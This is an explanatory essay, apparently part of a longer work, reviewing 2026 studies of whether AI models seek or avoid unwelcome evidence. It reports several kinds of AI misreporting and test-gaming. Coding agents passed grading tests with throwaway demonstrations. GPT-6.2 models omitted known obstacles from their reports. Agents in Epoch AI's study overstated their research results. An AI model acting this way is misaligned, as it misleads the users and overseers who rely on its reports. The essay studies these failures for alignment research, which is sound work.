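Assigning a model a persona can also bias its reasoning. Dash, Reymond and colleagues (2026), in *Persona-Assigned Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Motivated Reasoning*, told eight models to answer as people with particular political or social characteristics. Models with a persona were up to 9% worse at telling true headlines from false ones than models without one. Models with a political persona were up to 90% more likely to interpret figures from a study of gun control correctly when the right answer suited the persona's politics. Prompts meant to remove the bias mostly failed.

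Both figures are the largest effects, not averages. The effect on gun control is also what one would expect from a model playing its part well, since a novelist who can read tables may still have a partisan character misread an unwelcome one. The failure of the debiasing prompts is more interesting, but they may have failed because the model was still under instruction to play the part.

Language models that are not given personas do not seem to reason like partisans. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (Pate, He and colleagues, 2026) repeated four political experiments with ten models. In one of the original experiments, people who knew they would have to justify their party affiliation moved towards their party's position on an energy law. The models read the same material and gave numerical ratings. Pate and colleagues then checked whether the conditions that produced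 more support among people also produced more in the models. The correlations for individual studies were mostly weak, ranging from −0.26 to 0.53 on a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 means that the conditions ranked in the same order for people and models.

Pate and colleagues had to exclude several models from some comparisons, and one from all four, because the models declined to answer too often. Models also have no party of their own to defend, although they tend to lean left, so the researchers compared their answers with those of Democrats where the original studies reported results by party.

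Together, the two studies suggest that models can imitate motivated reasoning when a prompt assigns them a persona, but that the cues that produce it in people often don't produce it in models. Neither study provides much evidence about reward. If the bias comes from the persona, it should disappear when the persona is removed from the prompt, because the prompt doesn't change the model's weights. A habit learned from reward should remain when the prompt is neutral, and should differ between copies of the model trained with different rewards.

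### Choosing whether to look

The experiments described so far gave models the relevant facts, but *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (Tafveez, 2026) let models decide whether to get them. Each model was asked to launch a system in a field such as healthcare or fraud detection. It could inspect evidence about the system's safety first or launch at once. A successful launch earned 100 points, a failure after launch lost 150, and a cancelled launch earned nothing. Tafveez varied how likely a problem was, how serious it would be and how many points the model lost by inspecting the evidence.

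Claude Opus 4.8 looked in 96% of cases, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 72%, GPT-5.5 in 68% and o3 in 48%. The seriousness of the possible problem had the largest effect on whether models looked. For example, o3 looked in 15% of cases when the problem was negligible and in 89% when it was severe.

Skipping the evidence can be the right choice under the game's scoring rules. Suppose that every problem would cause a failure after launch, and that the model cancels the launch if it finds one. If the chance of a problem is p, looking avoids an average loss of 150p points. When looking deducts 60 points, it raises the average score only if p is above 40%. A model that tried only to maximize its average score would therefore skip the evidence when p is 10% and look when p is 70%.

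The models did not follow this calculation closely. Tafveez deducted 0, 10, 30 or 60 points for looking. Across these amounts, a model that followed the calculation would look in half of the cases when the chance of a problem was 10% and in all of them when it was 70%. The real models' rate of looking rose by at most 21 percentage points between those two conditions. Yet the models weighed expected gains against losses in nearly all of their explanations, so the explanations are weak evidence of what drove the decisions.

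In another experiment, on 50 selected scenarios, Tafveez tested whether models avoid evidence because they would have to act on it. In one version, looking had no direct downside, but the model would have to deal with any problem it found, which might delay or cancel the launch.

| Share of cases in which the model looked | GPT-5.5 | o3 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
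| Looking is free | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Looking costs 60 points | 33% | 18% | 72% | 32% |
| Looking is free, but may lead to delay or cancellation | 100% | 40% | 100% | 90% |

The o3 result in the last row is the closest here to the sealed envelope, because o3 declined to look in 60% of cases even though looking was free. When Tafveez kept the duty to deal with problems but removed the threat of cancellation, o3 looked in 86% of cases, which suggests it was mainly avoiding the loss of the launch rather than the knowledge itself. The duty had the opposite effect on two other models when looking meant losing 60 points, raising the share of cases in which they looked from 33% to 55% for GPT-5.5 and from 72% to 96% for Opus. This may be because the duty made an inspection sound like part of the procedure.

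None of the explanations for skipping information were classified as strategic ignorance. But the coding rules gave priority to any comparison of gains and losses, and every prompt included the numbers needed to make one. Tafveez warns that a model could avoid information without writing that it was doing so.

The models also had unusual help, because they read in the prompt that evidence might exist and that they could choose to look. An agent at work has to notice for itself that a check is missing. Because Tafveez tested only finished models, the differences between them could come from reward training, the text they learned from, or instructions their developers gave them about caution.

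### Coding agents before and after reward training

A direct comparison by Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CodeMidas*, provides evidence against the worry. They trained Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 model on 5,545 programming tasks. In each task, the model had to restore a missing part of a program, and it earned a reward of 1 if its work passed hidden tests and 0 if it didn't.

Late in training, the agent made an average of 40.1 requests to read or search the code before it changed anything, up from 27.2 early in training. After its last change, it ran 2.53 different checks, up from 2.03. It also searched more on three outside sets of tasks, where the number of checks rose from 0.80 to 0.96, from 0.93 to 0.99 and from 2.01 to 2.61.

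Checking seems to have helped agents complete tasks. Among attempts at the same task at the same stage of training, those in which the agent wrote and ran its own checks passed 4.2 percentage points more often. The checks may not have caused all of this difference, since an agent that understands a task may find it easier both to solve and to check.

Ye and colleagues also tried to make the hidden tests reliable by discarding tasks if a reviewing model found that the tests accepted a wrong solution or rejected a right one. An agent that missed a fault was therefore likely to lose its reward. Their result is compatible with the earlier worked example, in which an agent learned to skip its last check because the grader missed most hidden faults.

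Training on looser tests would be more informative. For another purpose, Ye and colleagues trained the same model on about 8,000 tasks without this cleaning and filtering. It solved 4.5 percentage points fewer of their validation tasks than the model trained on the filtered set. If it also ran fewer checks, that would be some of the best evidence yet that lax grading teaches agents not to check. But the unfiltered tasks differed in other ways too, so a better experiment would keep the same tasks and weaken only their tests.

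Other comparisons of models before and after training have found the opposite, as in Zou and colleagues' simulated clinic and Sin and colleagues' evidence-gathering games. But in neither case could the evidence have made the agent worse off.

In *Building to the Test* (2026), coding agents were asked to build a library, a collection of code for other programs to use. When they could use the grading tests as they worked, they passed them by building the tested behaviour into a throwaway demonstration, and left the library itself unused or missing. Without the tests, they built too little of the library. So access to the tests shifted the agents' effort towards the tested behaviour. One would expect training on such tests to have this effect, but the paper compares agents with and without the tests, rather than before and after training. The results also don't show whether an agent failed to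 check that the library worked, or knew that it didn't and said nothing.

### Obstacles missing from reports

In November 2026, OpenAI reported a failing of the last kind in two new models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) reviews the safety document OpenAI published with the models. They did about as well as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most tests of alignment, meaning how well a model's behaviour fits what its developers intend, but were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work".

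OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports two tests in which models failed to mention obstacles, such as a missing file, that had blocked their work. OpenAI substantially reduced these omissions by adding instructions to Codex, its coding agent. Since instructions were enough to make the models mention many more obstacles, they must often have been able to do so already, so limited ability cannot be the main explanation.

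Reward could explain why models leave obstacles out of their reports. If graders prefer reports of finished work, training will favour those omissions. But GPT-6 Astra and the GPT-6.2 models may differ in much besides the rewards they trained on, so comparing them cannot show which difference mattered. OpenAI also presents the new models as doing better work with fewer words, and a shorter report can easily omit an obstacle. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section called "Blocker Deception", which suggests something more deliberate than brevity. A report that doesn't mention a missing file misleads the user whether or not the omission is deliberate.

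Models also exaggerate what they have achieved. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI published *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, in which two models tried to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol had achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 had achieved 2%, but both models overstated their results in their write-ups.

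An overstated write-up can come from any of the three failings. The model may not have run the experiment that would have exposed the weakness, may have run it and explained the result away, or may have understood the result and left it out. A log of the experiments would help show which of these happened. If the log contains a clear negative result that the write-up doesn't mention, the model did run the experiment. If the model's chain of thought also discusses the result correctly, it understood the result and left it out.

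### Ability, imitation and length

Some failures that look like wishful thinking are probably due to incompetence. *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) summarises a study by Kirgis and colleagues, who gave agents six days and thousands of dollars of computing to answer the central questions of two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions, and the original researchers scored the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6. Kirgis and colleagues partly blame ineffective backtracking and poor judgement of what a publishable paper requires.

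An agent that keeps going after its experiments have failed may be ignoring bad news or may have no better idea, and its log would look much the same either way. One way to distinguish the two is to check whether its errors are mostly in its favour. An agent that is only incompetent should overlook favourable results about as often as unfavourable ones, and should sometimes understate its work. Epoch AI found that agents overstated their work, which incompetence alone doesn't explain well unless agents find it harder to judge their failures than their successes.

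Imitation explains the direction better. People who write research papers and progress reports tend to stress what worked, and a model may have picked this up from their writing before any reward training. Developers usually have a copy of the model from before reward training and could give both versions the same experimental log to write up. The earlier version might write worse reports in general, so they should compare which results each version leaves out, not how good the reports are.

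The effect of length limits is even simpler to test. Researchers could ask a model for a 100-word report and a 1,000-word report on the same work. If the obstacles appear only in the longer report, the model left them out of the shorter one for lack of space, although it still ranked them below what it kept. If the short report included three minor successes but omitted the missing file, the omission would be hard to explain by length alone.

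Length could affect checks as well as reports. Ye and colleagues allowed very long attempts and did not reduce the reward for longer ones. On two of their three outside sets of tasks, the agents took more turns after training, so they may have run more checks simply because they did more of everything. On the third, which involved writing whole programs, the average fell from 155 turns to 123, but the agents still read and searched more. Training with a penalty for length, which developers also use, might well have affected checking differently.

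### Rewarding models for admitting faults

Developers can also try to train the omissions away. Joglekar and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI describe one method in *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*. After the model answers, the researchers ask it for a confession, a separate account of whether it followed its instructions and where it fell short. A grader scores the confession only for honesty, and the confession doesn't affect the score for the original answer.

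Keeping the scores separate matters because the agent in the worked example received less reward for being honest. With separate scores, a model can admit that it took a shortcut without losing reward.

Joglekar and colleagues trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke bad behaviour. On average, the model broke its instructions and then failed to admit it in 4.4% of cases. The confession rate this implies depends on how often the model misbehaved. It would be 78% if the model broke its instructions in 20% of cases, but only 56% if it did so in 10%. The training made confessions only modestly more honest, so much of the model's willingness to confess was already there, and simply asking for a confession may produce much of the benefit without training. OpenAI's experience with the added instructions in Codex is consistent with this.

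Rewarding a model for admitting faults can also produce false admissions. Similarly, the models in Bottman and Oblomkov's experiment learned to report bugs in correct programs when the reward for bad news was too high. A grader therefore has to check that the admitted fault is real, which is easier when a model says it skipped a test than when it vaguely admits to carelessness.

Confessions are better suited to revealing facts that a model left out than facts it never looked for. An agent that didn't run the last check cannot confess to the fault the check would have found. If asked, it can admit that it didn't run the check, and the user can then run it.
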